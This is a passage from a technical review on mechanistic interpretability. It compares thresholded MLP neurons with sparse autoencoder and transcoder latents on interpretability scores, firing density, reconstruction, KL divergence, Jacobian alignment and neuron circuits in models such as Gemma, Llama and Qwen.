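With 50 units per group, the difference between top-10 neurons and SAE latents is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally interpretable. It does suggest that transcoder latents are easier to interpret than SAE latents, mainly because more of them respond to surface patterns.

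The study also provides little evidence about firing density. Thresholding removes weak activations, and the annotator saw only the strongest, so the first two groups should look much the same apart from the random choice of neurons. The study is still relevant to the wider question because it compares neurons and latents on their strongest activations, where weak noise can't hide a neuron's meaning. The SAE latents had no visible advantage there, and 70% of them had no clear pattern. This is a poor result compared with the study by Bricken and colleagues, where the median latent scored 12 out of 14.

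After practising on labelled examples, the annotator tried to guess which of the four methods each unit came from. The guesses were right for 86% of the unthresholded neurons, but only 28% of the top-10 neurons, 13% of the SAE latents and 18% of the transcoder latents, where random guessing gives 25%. The annotator recognised the unthresholded neurons by their small, variable activation values rather than by what they responded to. Thresholded neurons therefore look like latents on the screen, but the two could still differ in how many units have a clear meaning.

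A further comparison in the paper is more favourable to learned dictionaries. Ye and colleagues matched each neuron's output vector with the most similar one in the transcoder, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Only 527 pairs had a similarity above 0.9. For 41% of neurons and 66% of latents, the best match was below 0.3. The team then labelled samples from each group by hand:

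| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and latents that match | 7 | 16 | 27 | 46% |
| Neurons without a match | 1 | 8 | 41 | 18% |
| Latents without a match | 6 | 14 | 23 | 47% |

The neurons that the transcoder did not reproduce were much less interpretable than the latents with no matching neuron. So the transcoder seems to have kept some of the clearest neurons and added other directions that are about as easy to interpret. This doesn't show that the model itself uses those directions, and Ye and colleagues suspect that some are artefacts of training the transcoder.

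### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams made different choices about almost everything, including how many neurons to keep per token. Paulo and colleagues kept 32 at their strictest setting, and Ye and colleagues kept 10. Neither team published firing densities, but we can calculate the average density by dividing the number of units active per token by the total number of units.

| Comparison | Density of neurons | Density of latents | Neurons' density relative to latents' |
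|---|---|---|---|
| Top 32 neurons and 16k latents, Gemma 2 9B | 0.22% | about 0.27% | 0.8 times |
| Top 32 neurons and 131k latents, Gemma 2 9B | 0.22% | 0.03% | 7 times |
| Top 32 neurons and 262k latents, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22% | below 0.023% | at least 10 times |
| Top 10 neurons and 16k SAE latents, Gemma 2 2B | 0.11% | about 0.6% | 0.2 times |
| Top 10 neurons and 16k transcoder latents, Gemma 2 2B | 0.11% | 0.54% | 0.2 times |

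In most of the comparisons by Paulo and colleagues, latents had the advantage of firing more rarely than neurons, but in those by Ye and colleagues, neurons had that advantage. The neurons' advantage may be twice as large as the table shows, because Ye and colleagues ranked neurons by absolute value but counted only positive activations.

This difference probably explains little of the disagreement. In Llama, Paulo and colleagues reduced the neurons' density eightfold without changing the median detection score, and going from 32 neurons to 10 reduces it only threefold. The difference could matter more if the neurons' meaning is clear only at very high activations, but nobody has published scores for the same neurons on the same test at both settings.

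Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model can't explain why their results differ. In one study, the model's thresholded neurons scored 0.53 on detection, against 0.79 for latents trained on MLP output. In the other, neurons scored 0.807 and latents 0.817. The teams may have used different layers, but Ye and colleagues describe the latents' lead in autointerp scores as small across their experiments.

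**The mix of active and inactive texts.** Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each, while SAEBench uses four active and ten inactive. With $h$ and $f$ again standing for the shares of active and inactive texts that the judge accepts, the two scores are

$$S_{\text{detection}} = \frac{h + (1-f)}{2}, \qquad S_{\text{SAEBench}} = \frac{4h + 10(1-f)}{14}$$

When neurons and latents have the same $f$, any gap between them is 1.75 times as large on detection as on SAEBench. On SAEBench's scale, the detection gap of 0.11 between Gemma's top-32 neurons and the 16k latents would be about 0.06, and Llama's gap of 0.26 would be about 0.15. Both are still far larger than 0.010.

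A difference in $f$ could hide more of the gap, but not enough to explain the Llama result. For a detection gap of 0.26 to appear as 0.010 on SAEBench, the judge would have to accept 84 percentage points more of the latents' active texts and 32 points more of their inactive texts. That is hardly plausible, so the mix of texts explains only part of the disagreement.

Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o as both explainer and judge, while Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B. When Paulo and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the explainer, the median scores for latents changed by only 0.01. With Claude as the judge, fuzzing scores stayed the same and detection scores fell by 0.02. A stronger explainer might help more with neurons, whose examples are often mixed, but no published result tests this. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that choices in the scoring pipeline together change scores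 more than the type of SAE does. Comparisons within either study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them.

Ye and colleagues compared neurons with latents from a fairly weak dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues found that autointerp scores are better for wider dictionaries and at low L0, but the Gemma dictionary that Ye and colleagues used had only 16,000 latents and an L0 near 100. Chanin's score of 0.839 came from a dictionary with 65,000 latents for the residual stream one layer earlier in the same model. Against that dictionary, the top-10 neurons would be 0.067 behind instead of 0.010, and thresholding would have closed 48% of the gap instead of 86%. These figures are rough because the two studies may have used different judge models.

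Paulo and colleagues found a smaller effect of width within one study. Their 131k latents scored 0.04 higher on detection than their 16k latents, which is equivalent to about 0.02 on SAEBench if $f$ is the same. Moving from the residual stream to the MLP output lowered the scores of Llama's latents by a similar amount. The choice of dictionary could therefore explain the near tie that Ye and colleagues found, but it can't explain why Llama's neurons scored close to chance in the other study.

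**Positive and negative activations.** Ye and colleagues counted only positive activations, so the explainer had to describe only the positive side of each neuron. Paulo and colleagues may have mixed positive and negative activations. This difference could account for the whole density-matched gap in Gemma but only a small part of the gap in Llama, so it can't resolve the conflict over Llama.

The strength of the test activations most likely explains the rest of the difference. Two of the four active texts in SAEBench are the strongest available, and the other two come disproportionately from the upper part of the range. Paulo and colleagues take only a tenth of their active texts from the top decile, and as many from the bottom one. Including weaker activations hurts latents too, because the judge is less accurate on them, but neurons would lose more if only their very strongest activations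 have a consistent meaning.

Shen's experiment on clinical-trial text supports this, although its "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream. When the test included weak passages as well as strong ones, the coordinates' scores fell more than the latents' did. But the coordinates scored clearly lower than the latents on both versions of the test, so the strength of the passages may not explain the whole difference.

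Neither team reported neuron scores separately for strong and weak activations, so the published averages can't show how much of the difference in Llama is explained by how strongly the texts activate the neurons. To find out, researchers could take the same top-10 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, keep the explanations and the judge fixed, and score each decile of the remaining activations separately.

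## Whether a neuron's strongest activations are a fair sample of it

Thresholding discards nearly everything a neuron does, so a score for a thresholded neuron describes a small and unusual sample of its activity. The argument that this is fair has four steps:

1. Researchers judge latents only by the text on which they fire.
2. By the same standard, they should judge neurons only where neurons matter to the model.
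3. A neuron matters when it is strongly active.
4. Researchers can therefore ignore its weak activations.

The claim about latents is mostly right, but a latent at zero adds nothing to the dictionary's output, while a neuron below the cut-off still adds to the layer's output. The text on which a latent fires therefore covers everything it does. The difference is smaller for a whole dictionary, because a dictionary also misses part of the layer's activity, and nobody scores that part for interpretability. Even so, the ten strongest neurons in the study by Ye and colleagues missed much more of the layer's activity than the SAE did.

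Whether researchers should judge a neuron only by its strongest activations depends on what they want to know. To explain why a model predicted a certain word, they need to know what the neurons strongly active at that point respond to. But to predict the effect of permanently switching a neuron off, they need to know about all of its activity.

### Sort evals with strong and weak examples

The sort eval that Ameisen and colleagues used comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The original version shows the judge the examples that activate each unit most strongly, so it is biased towards strong activations. This bias matters little for a latent if its weaker examples look similar to its strongest ones.

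Shabalin and Piotrowski used the test to check whether the choice of examples matters more for neurons. They compared sign-split neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with latents from a transcoder for the same layer. In each trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten excerpts for each of two units and decided which unit a further excerpt belonged to. The excerpts were up to 40 tokens long and came from a sample of 10 million tokens. The team ran 500 trials per configuration and chose the ten excerpts in two ways:

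- **Top sampling** takes the ten excerpts with the highest activations.
- **Quantile sampling** sorts all of a unit's stored excerpts by activation, splits them into ten groups of equal size, and takes one at random from each.

Neurons scored about as well as latents with top sampling, but clearly worse with quantile sampling. If accuracy is around 90%, the difference between two configurations of 500 trials each has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so there could still be a small gap between neurons and latents with top sampling.

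Neither version compares the two kinds of unit at the density that latents normally have. Top sampling gives every unit the same density of one token in a million (ten excerpts from 10 million tokens), but the average latent in this transcoder fires about 180 times as often. Quantile sampling covers everything that passes the top-k cut-off. Even at the smallest $k$ in the paper, 32, the average neuron fires on 0.16% of tokens per sign, about nine times as often as the average latent. The neurons' weaker examples therefore come from much further down their range than the latents' do. Quantile sampling with a $k$ of about 4 to 6 would be a fairer test.

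The tie at the top agrees with the hand-labelling by Ye and colleagues, which also relied on each unit's ten strongest texts.

### Several meanings within one neuron

Scores could fall on weaker examples because weak activations are noise, or because a neuron responds to several different things, some more strongly than others. Shabalin and Piotrowski favour the second explanation in an appendix.

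They chose 50 random neurons from the same layer and took each one's 4,096 strongest positive activations in a million tokens, roughly the top 0.4%. They represented each of these tokens by the activations of the layer's other neurons, leaving out the eight that fire most often. They then sorted each neuron's tokens into 16 clusters with k-means, which divides points into a fixed number of groups by proximity.

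A sort eval within each neuron tested whether its clusters had different meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw ten texts from each of two clusters and assigned another text to one of them. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder version, the model saw only strong examples of the four other neurons most closely associated with each cluster, and no texts from the clusters. It was still right 76% of the time, so a few accompanying neurons often indicate which meaning a neuron has on a given token.

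But the 93% doesn't prove the neurons are polysemantic. K-means produces 16 clusters whether or not the data has natural groups. A neuron that responds only to colours might yield one cluster for red and another for blue, which a judge could easily tell apart. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't cluster the activations of single latents in the same way, so there is no baseline for how distinct an interpretable unit's clusters would be.

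One of their examples does show unrelated meanings. Neuron 5039 fires on "red", "transparent", "visible" and "appearing". When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", this neuron is active along with one that responds to colours in general and one that responds to similar strings such as "ted", "teddy" and "red". None of them represents red alone, but the combination is fairly specific. One of the team's transcoders has a latent that fires only on "red", and a weighted sum of four neurons approximates its output direction with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. Two of the four had activations below 1 on this prompt, while neuron 5039 was at 5.3, so weak activations may help to specify a meaning that a strong activation leaves ambiguous.

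In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also found several meanings among neurons' strongest activations. They had a language model list every pattern it found in the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, split the list into single conditions, and group similar ones. The average neuron had 4.5 to 5.5 groups in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. The counts depend on the grouping method and the prompt, which encouraged long lists. The difference between models is more informative because it fits the results of Paulo and colleagues, whose thresholded neurons scored near chance in Llama and clearly better in Gemma.

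In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of each neuron's activations, sorted them into five clusters by meaning, and had a language model describe each cluster. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, the model described clusters about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

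To check the descriptions, the team generated new text to match each one and measured how well the neuron's activation separated this text from ordinary text. The best of a neuron's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, but the average over all five was only 0.65 (chance is 0.5). Many of the clusters may therefore not correspond to anything that reliably activates the neuron. The method also ranks 512-token excerpts by their average activation, so an excerpt in which the neuron fires strongly on a single word could easily fall outside the top 1%.

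### Coherent examples from meaningless directions

If even the top 0.4% of a neuron's activations can contain several meanings, a score based on the ten strongest examples may be too favourable. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues warned about this before sparse dictionaries existed, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied the 768-dimensional vector that BERT, an older language model, produces for a whole sentence. They call its coordinates neurons, although they aren't MLP neurons. For each of 25 coordinates, they looked for a common pattern in the ten sentences with the highest values.

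The sentences that activated a coordinate most strongly usually shared a pattern, but the pattern depended on the source of the text. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking documents or other objects out of bags and pockets. Across four text collections, the average coordinate had 2.5 different patterns.

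The team also annotated the top sentences for random directions:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values on a coordinate | 80% |
| Highest values in a random direction | 82% |
| Random choice | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each text collection occupies its own region. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction are therefore often close to each other and have something in common.

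Studies of thresholded neurons are less exposed to this problem because they mostly use large, mixed collections of web text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for its own neurons, whose strongest examples came from at least two parts of a diverse corpus, but acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

A test on a mixed corpus still needs a control. In Shen's experiment on clinical-trial text, a fifth of random directions passed when the test used only the strongest passages. Shabalin and Piotrowski report results on the strongest passages for neurons and latents but not for random directions, so the tie they found between neurons and latents could partly reflect how easy the test is on those passages.

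A test on top examples also checks only half of what an explanation implies. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes such tests as a form of binarizing, where inputs in a top percentile count as 1 and all others as 0. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that the usual rating of top inputs measures how many of them fit the explanation, but not how many of the inputs that fit the explanation activate the neuron. They recommend the correlation between concept and activation over all inputs.

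The two measures can differ greatly. In the section on firing density, a perfect description of the invented neuron still scored 0.97 on detection when the neuron's density was 0.02%, a tenth of the concept's frequency. At that density, the correlation between the concept and the binary version of the neuron is only

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0002 \times (1-0.002)}{0.002 \times (1-0.0002)}} \approx 0.32$$

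### How much of a neuron's effect comes from the top

A neuron's strongest activations could still be the right ones to study if they account for most of its effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then calculated what share of the total change came from the images that activated the neuron most.

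For comparison, we can calculate how a language-model neuron's output would be distributed if its activations followed a Laplace distribution. The size of its contribution to the layer is proportional to its absolute activation. The strongest share $p$ of its activations would then account for the following share of its total squared contribution:

$$p\left(1 + \ell + \frac{\ell^2}{2}\right), \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

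| Strongest inputs included | Share of causal effect, ResNet-50 | Share of squared contribution, Laplace neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | 31% | 60% |
| 50% | 77% | 97% |

A single strong activation matters more than a typical one. In ResNet-50, the top 0.2% of images have about eight times their proportional share of the effect, and for the Laplace neuron, 26 times. But weaker activations are so numerous that they account for most of the total effect. So the claim that neurons matter when they are strongly active is reasonable for explaining one prediction but wrong as a description of the whole neuron.

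Both columns may understate how much the strongest activations matter. Oikarinen and Weng added up absolute changes, so many small effects in opposite directions count in full even if they cancel out. The strongest activations also matter more in the last block of their network, where the top 10% of images account for 39% of the effect. In a language-model neuron with heavier tails than a Laplace distribution, the strongest activations would also have a larger share. The next section covers experiments that remove weak activations from language models directly.

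Weak activations can also have a clear meaning of their own. One neuron in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Anyone who looked only at the top images would take it for a snow detector. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which they fit to its whole range of activations.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, report a similar result for language models. When they sorted a unit's activations by the topic of the text, the distribution for each topic was roughly bell-shaped. In the units most relevant to the topics, these distributions often had different centres and overlapped little. One unit in Llama 3.2 3B had middling values on core technology news, while its highest values tended towards business and its lowest towards world news and sport. Suppressing only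 the range typical of one topic did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other topics than switching off the whole unit.

The units in that study are coordinates of the hidden state, not MLP neurons. Their activations follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so the highest ones are the end of a continuum. The distribution for a gated MLP neuron has a sharp peak near zero and heavy tails, which makes it more plausible that its strong activations play a special role.

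Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared hidden-state coordinates with latents over their full distributions. Suppose a text can belong to one of $k$ classes, and $f_i$ is the distribution of a unit's activations on class $i$. Their separability score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i$$

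where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every class and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. These are the averages for Gemma 2 2B:

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 16k latents | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
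| 65k latents | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The latents' lead is large, but some of it may come from firing density. Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all fall in one class, so a latent that fires on a single text gets a perfect score, while a coordinate that is nonzero on every text never can. The latents were also more useful for removing a concept, which is better evidence of a real advantage. When the team weakened each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target class, latents allowed more selective removal than coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons.

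### Latents that copy neurons

Defenders of thresholding reply that many latents are little more than thresholded neurons. Researchers who accept such a latent as interpretable without asking about the neuron's weaker activity can hardly object to thresholding the neuron directly.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call these latents neuron features. A latent qualifies if its encoder and decoder both match the same neuron. The encoder, the direction the latent reads from the input, must align with the neuron's input direction for one sign, which is the sum or difference of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$. The decoder, the direction the latent adds to the output, must align with the neuron's output vector. The required cosine similarity is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. In most of the transcoders they examined, latents above the threshold form a separate group.

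Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but account for a large part of the activity. The table shows six of the 13 transcoders at a threshold of 0.7.

| Transcoder | Share of latents, later half of layers | Share of activations, earlier half | Share of activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, low L0 | 4% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B, low L0 | 7% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B, low L0 | 18% | 22% | 55% |
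| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow | 31% | 24% | 34% |

Across all 13, neuron features account for 14% to 59% of activations in the later half of the model, and for more than half in seven of them.

Latents that copy neurons usually fire less often than the neurons themselves. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median such latent fires about a third as often as its neuron, even when top-k thresholding limits the layer to 32 active neurons per token. Dictionary training therefore seems to apply a stricter cut-off than the top-k threshold.

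A neuron's activation predicts well, but not perfectly, whether the matching latent fires. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a median AUC of about 0.998 for latents whose encoders align with the neuron at 0.85 or more. Even so, the neuron's strongest tokens can include many on which the latent doesn't fire. If a latent fires on 0.05% of tokens, an AUC of 0.998 means that the number of inactive tokens ranked above a firing token is, on average, about four times the total number of firing tokens.

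The transcoder's latents evidently use some neuron activity that a top-32 baseline discards. When a neuron feature is the most active latent on a token, its neuron's median rank in the layer is 12, but when it is the 32nd most active, the median rank is about 250, far below the usual cut-off. Some of these neurons may have small activations in general, so that a rank of 250 is high for them.

The reply works against anyone who trusts these particular latents and dismisses thresholded neurons, but it is a weaker defence of ignoring weak activations. A transcoder can keep only a few latents active per token, and large activations reduce its error the most, so training would favour large activations even if small ones were meaningful. Shabalin and Piotrowski themselves suspect, from informal checks, that low activations can be at least as interpretable as high ones.

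How researchers sample the latents also matters. Only about 7% of the latents in the later layers of the Gemma 3 4B dictionary are neuron features, so if researchers sample at random, the dictionary's average score depends almost entirely on other latents. Weighting the scores by firing frequency would raise the neuron features' share to about half. The argument that latents are thresholded neurons therefore applies much better to the latents active on a typical token than to those in most published comparisons.

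### Reading a score from the top of the range

A description that scores well on a neuron's strongest examples probably fits the text when the neuron fires that strongly, but it may fail when the neuron is moderately active. Text that fits the description may also leave the neuron below the activation cut-off. Researchers who publish a description of a thresholded neuron should therefore include the cut-off and, preferably, a separate score for each part of the range above it.

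This matters because the activations researchers encounter are rarely the strongest. In 10 million tokens, the average sign-split neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B passes a top-32 cut-off about 15,600 times, so a label based on its ten strongest excerpts has been tested on fewer than one in 1,000 of the activations it is supposed to explain. The average latent fires about 1,800 times, so its ten strongest excerpts cover about one in 180 of its activations. That is also a small sample, but the quantile sort evals suggest that a latent's label is more likely than a neuron's to hold for the rest.

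## What thresholded neurons keep and lose of the model's computation and concepts

A layer's strongest neurons can be easy to describe and still leave out most of what the layer does. Researchers check for this by measuring how closely those neurons alone reproduce the layer's output, and how well the whole model predicts text when the layer keeps only those neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, neurons did better on one measure and transcoders on the other.

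### Reconstruction and replacement

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{y}-\bar{\mathbf{y}}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the layer's true output, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the sparse version, and $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ is the average output. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and always outputting the average gives an FVU of 1. Ye and colleagues reported an explained variance of 0.16 for ten neurons in Gemma 2 2B, which corresponds to an FVU of 0.84.

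To measure replacement, researchers put the sparse version into every MLP layer at once, run the model, and compare its next-token probabilities $Q$ with the original probabilities $P$. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over many tokens:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. If the original model gives one token a probability of 100% and the altered model gives it 50%, the divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

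A sparse version of a layer's output can have a low FVU and still ruin the model's predictions, or have a high FVU and preserve them. Suppose the output varies along two directions, with a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second, and the rest of the model uses only the second. Reproducing only the first direction gives an FVU of 0.1 but ruins the predictions, while reproducing only the second gives an FVU of 0.9 and leaves the predictions unchanged.

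On Gemma 3 4B, the plain top-k neurons had high KL and an FVU above 1, which means a constant output would have reconstructed the layer better. *Circuit Tracing* similarly found that its thresholded-neuron baseline performed worse than a dictionary.

An FVU above 1 is surprising for neurons that belong to the layer itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect the normalization step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP block. This step gives every output roughly the same length, so it stretches the smaller output of a few neurons to the length of the full one. If the two outputs have equal length and a cosine similarity of $c$, the error relative to the squared length of the true output is

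$$\frac{\|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2} = 2(1-c)$$

This error is above 1 whenever $c$ is below 0.5. Multiplying the sparse output by $c$ would reduce it to $1-c^2$. At a similarity of $c=0.4$, the error would fall from 1.2 to 0.84. So part of the failure may come from the output's scale, which is easy to correct.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then added one learned linear map per layer:

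$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{recon}}\,\mathbf{y}_k + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{y}_k$ is the output of the top $k$ neurons. The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and 10,000 training steps on web text adjust it to reduce both FVU and KL. After training, the neurons had a lower KL than the transcoders, but their FVU was still substantially higher. The team found the same pattern in other Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

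They also tried adding a skip connection, a second linear map from the layer's input to its output, and then a learned correction for each neuron. Both additions improved FVU but not KL. In the main text, they report that these additions closed some of the reconstruction gap on Gemma 3 4B. According to the appendix, which covers all the models, neurons with a skip connection reconstruct the output better than transcoders do.

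Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That may be true, but the comparison is uneven because the neurons' maps were trained to reduce KL, while transcoders are ordinarily trained only for reconstruction and sparsity.

### What the trained map changes

Adding a trained map does not change how the model's own neurons respond to input. The map comes after the selection, so a given input to the layer activates the same neurons with the same strength, and any description of the text that activates them still applies.

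The map $W_{\text{recon}}$ changes each neuron's output vector. A neuron normally adds $a_i\mathbf{w}_i$ to the layer's output, but with the map it adds $a_i W_{\text{recon}}\mathbf{w}_i$, so a description of what the original vector promotes may no longer fit. The result is best thought of as a narrow transcoder whose encoder comes from the model and whose decoder is partly trained.

In Gemma 3 4B, the map has about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with about 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,000 latents. The map can't create new detectors, but it can compensate for the missing neurons. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ can restore their average contribution, which simple thresholding removes. If certain weak neurons tend to be active together with a strong one, the matrix can add their usual effect to the strong neuron's output. The output then includes some of the discarded computation,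 but a list of active neurons doesn't show it.

The skip connection goes further, because it carries information around the neurons. Dictionaries can use one too. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) introduced transcoders with a skip connection and reported a better trade-off between interpretability and damage to the model's predictions. A fair test would give neurons and dictionaries the same skip connection and KL training. This should be feasible, since Shabalin and Piotrowski adapted their KL loss from a method for fine-tuning SAEs.

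The plain neuron baseline is therefore the untrained one, and it loses on both measures. The trained version shows that a few dozen neurons per token carry much of the information the model needs for its predictions, provided a trained map reads it out.

These experiments used at least 32 neurons per token. Matching the firing density of the Gemma 3 4B transcoder would leave only four to six, so the results don't show how well a density-matched set of neurons could replace the layer.

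### Attribution graphs and Jacobians at equal L0

To trace the steps behind a single prediction, Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs, in which the nodes are active units and the edges show how strongly one unit influences another or the predicted token. Because sparse units never reproduce a layer exactly, the graph also contains error nodes that supply the difference. With these nodes, the graph exactly reproduces the model's output on that prompt, but the error nodes are unexplained.

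The replacement score is the share of the input tokens' influence on the prediction that passes through units without passing through error nodes. Using all neurons gives a score of 1 because it leaves no error. Shabalin and Piotrowski class the score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name, because reducing errors raises it whether or not those errors affect the prediction.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and transcoders on 30 short prompts at equal L0. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons between 10 and 100 active units per token, but the top-k transcoders they trained themselves did not. Whether transcoders outscore neurons therefore depends on the dictionary's quality. Even the better dictionaries leave a lot unexplained. On a larger set of prompts, the median scores of nine public transcoders ranged from 0.40 to 0.66.

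Neuron graphs can be useful despite their lower scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski used one to study why the chat version of Gemma 3 27B produces distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They identified 41 neurons with descriptions related to emotion or apology, then multiplied each one's output vector by −4. The average distress rating fell from 5.1 to 3.9 out of 10, and the share of conversations rated 5 or higher fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on two general benchmarks didn't change. The experiment didn't include transcoder latents, so it doesn't establish which units work better for this purpose.

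A good reconstruction can also come from the wrong computation. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a dictionary could match a layer perfectly on its training data and still respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. One way to check is to compare Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of all the derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, so it describes how the output would respond to any small change. For an MLP block and a transcoder, the Jacobians are

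$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \mathbf{w}_i\,(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,a_i)^\top, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} \mathbf{d}_f\,\mathbf{e}_f^\top$$

where $\mathbf{e}_f$ and $\mathbf{d}_f$ are the directions that latent $f$ reads and writes. Thresholding the neurons keeps only some terms of the first sum. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between two such matrices, treated as long lists of numbers.

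Shabalin and Piotrowski matched L0 exactly in this test by keeping as many neurons on each token as the transcoder had active latents. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's alignment with the MLP was about 0.3. Across the later layers of six Gemma Scope transcoders, the neurons' alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders'. The square of the alignment is the largest share of the MLP's squared Jacobian that the sparse version can explain after rescaling, which is 9% for an alignment of 0.3 and 16% to 25% for 0.4 to 0.5.

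This result is stronger evidence for plain neurons than the KL result, because these neurons had no trained map. They have a built-in advantage, since every term they keep is an exact part of the MLP's Jacobian. They still miss most of the Jacobian, but so would any method with so few units. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the best possible alignment for the same number of terms, and the neurons came fairly close to it.

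Choosing neurons by activation also overlooks some that are highly sensitive to the input. If a gated neuron's two factors are $g = 5$ and $u = 0$, its activation is zero and thresholding discards it. But its gradient is about $5\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$, so a small change in the input could make it strongly active.

Nearly all of the transcoder's alignment came from neuron features, the latents that closely copy a single neuron. The other latents alone reached an alignment of only about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that these latents do little to explain the layer's local behaviour, but one of their experiments suggests otherwise. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and switching off those neurons cut the model's accuracy from 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same part of the layer's output,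 63 of them closely aligned with one of the neurons.

| Latents whose contribution they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| The 63 closely aligned latents | 75% |
| The 24 others | no noticeable change |
| All 87 | 31% |

They regard the other 24 latents as artefacts of incomplete training. But if those 24 did nothing, removing all 87 would have left accuracy near 75%. The 24 seem to act as a backup for the aligned latents, so testing the 24 alone understates their role.

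### Small circuits of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues used a standard benchmark to study how many neurons a model needs for subject-verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of the benchmark's four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

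A circuit here is a set of units at particular token positions. To test one, Arora and colleagues set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured $m$, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. Faithfulness is the share of the original preference that survives:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

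where "nothing" means that all units are at their averages. They also tested the reverse, removing only the circuit and checking that the preference disappears.

They ranked the units by an estimate of how much each one affects the choice of verb:

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ is the unit's activation on the original sentence and $v(x')$ its activation on the sentence with the other grammatical number. A neuron that fires strongly on both sentences gets a score near zero, although top-k thresholding would keep it.

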